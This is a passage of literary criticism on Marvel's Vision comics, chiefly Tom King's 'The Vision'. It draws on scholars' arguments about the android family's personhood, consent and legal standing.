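Two years after Johns's series, in "Avengers Disassembled", Wanda lost control of her powers. The Vision crashed an aircraft into Avengers Mansion and released a swarm of Ultrons, and the superhuman She-Hulk tore him in half. According to the blog Unearthly Visions, his friends had in the past connected him to some improbable machine and waited for him to recover. This time they counted him among the dead. The writer Fred Van Lente later made him one of the dead heroes who return in *Chaos War: Dead Avengers*. Van Lente told the blog, "screw the theological implications", and said he remembered no editorial objection to an android in the afterlife.

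After Iron Man rebuilt him, the Vision told Wanda that he forgave her for what had happened to him, but he could not forgive her for using him to hurt their friends. This is a person's complaint, because he objects to being used as a thing.

In *The Vision* (2015–16), by writer Tom King and artist Gabriel Hernández Walta, the Vision treats others in a way that invites a similar complaint. He builds himself a wife, Virginia, and teenage twins, Viv and Vin, and moves them to a suburb of Washington. Meller (2021), in *Posthumanizm i „syntezoidalny mimetyzm” w komiksie Vision*, describes how the family imitates ordinary life. They order and pay for a restaurant meal, ask the kitchen not to serve it, and leave after about as long as it would take people to eat. The Vision takes afternoon naps although he never gets tired. Virginia's love for him seems to be only a duty he programmed into her,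 though Meller thinks the family soon learns real emotions.

The neighbours remain hostile, and one of them calls the family "Fancy, red toasters". Simon's brother, the Grim Reaper, breaks in and stabs Viv, and Virginia kills him and buries the body. According to TV Tropes, a classmate's father films the burial and threatens to publish the video unless the family moves away. The Avengers send Victor Mancha, another of Ultron's creations, to spy on the household, and he kills Vin. Virginia kills Victor before the Vision can, confesses to the police and takes her own life.

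Henderson (2020), in *‘If You Prick Us Do We Not Bleed?’*, finds two arguments for the family's humanity in this story. The first is that they are sentient and vulnerable, so others owe them dignity and equality even if it was wrong to create them. This is a good argument as long as they really do feel, which King can make true in his story. The second is that they take revenge, which Henderson considers a distinctly human trait. This argument is much weaker, because it would make Ultron and the violent members of the family more human than the gentle members.

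Henderson's legal point is more persuasive, because the family have a person's responsibilities without a person's protection. Virginia hides the Reaper's body because she expects to be held responsible for killing him, yet it is unclear whether the law would have punished him for trying to kill three androids, and the Avengers never offer to look for him.

Henderson also compares the Vision to Frankenstein's creature, except that the Vision gets the companion he wants. Paul Bettany, who plays the Vision on screen, drew a similar comparison in an interview before the series *VisionQuest* began in October 2026. Popverse's *Marvel's Vision actor Paul Bettany says there are two kinds of robot* reports that he divided robot stories into *Pinocchio*, about becoming "a real boy", and *Frankenstein*, about asking who one is and what one is for. Johns's Vision, who goes looking for his maker, belongs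 with Frankenstein's creature, and he already asks questions that only a person could ask.

Scholars seem to have overlooked Johns's series. Henderson skips from the Vision's origin to the films, and Peppard skips from Byrne's stories to 2004. Meller doesn't name the series either, and claims that most writers before King stressed the Vision's robotic side and neglected his efforts to become more human. That is true of Byrne but not of Thomas or Englehart, and Johns's ending also counts against Meller's claim.

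Peppard makes the most serious criticism of the family King gave the Vision. The Vision used Wanda's brain pattern to make Virginia, apparently with Wanda's permission, but it is unclear whether Virginia could have consented to a marriage that began when he switched her on. Ultron had made the Vision to serve a purpose, and the Vision made Virginia to serve one too. Her early devotion is also poor evidence that she recognised him as a person, because he had built it in. Victoria, by contrast, was reluctant to help him at first and could have sent him away.
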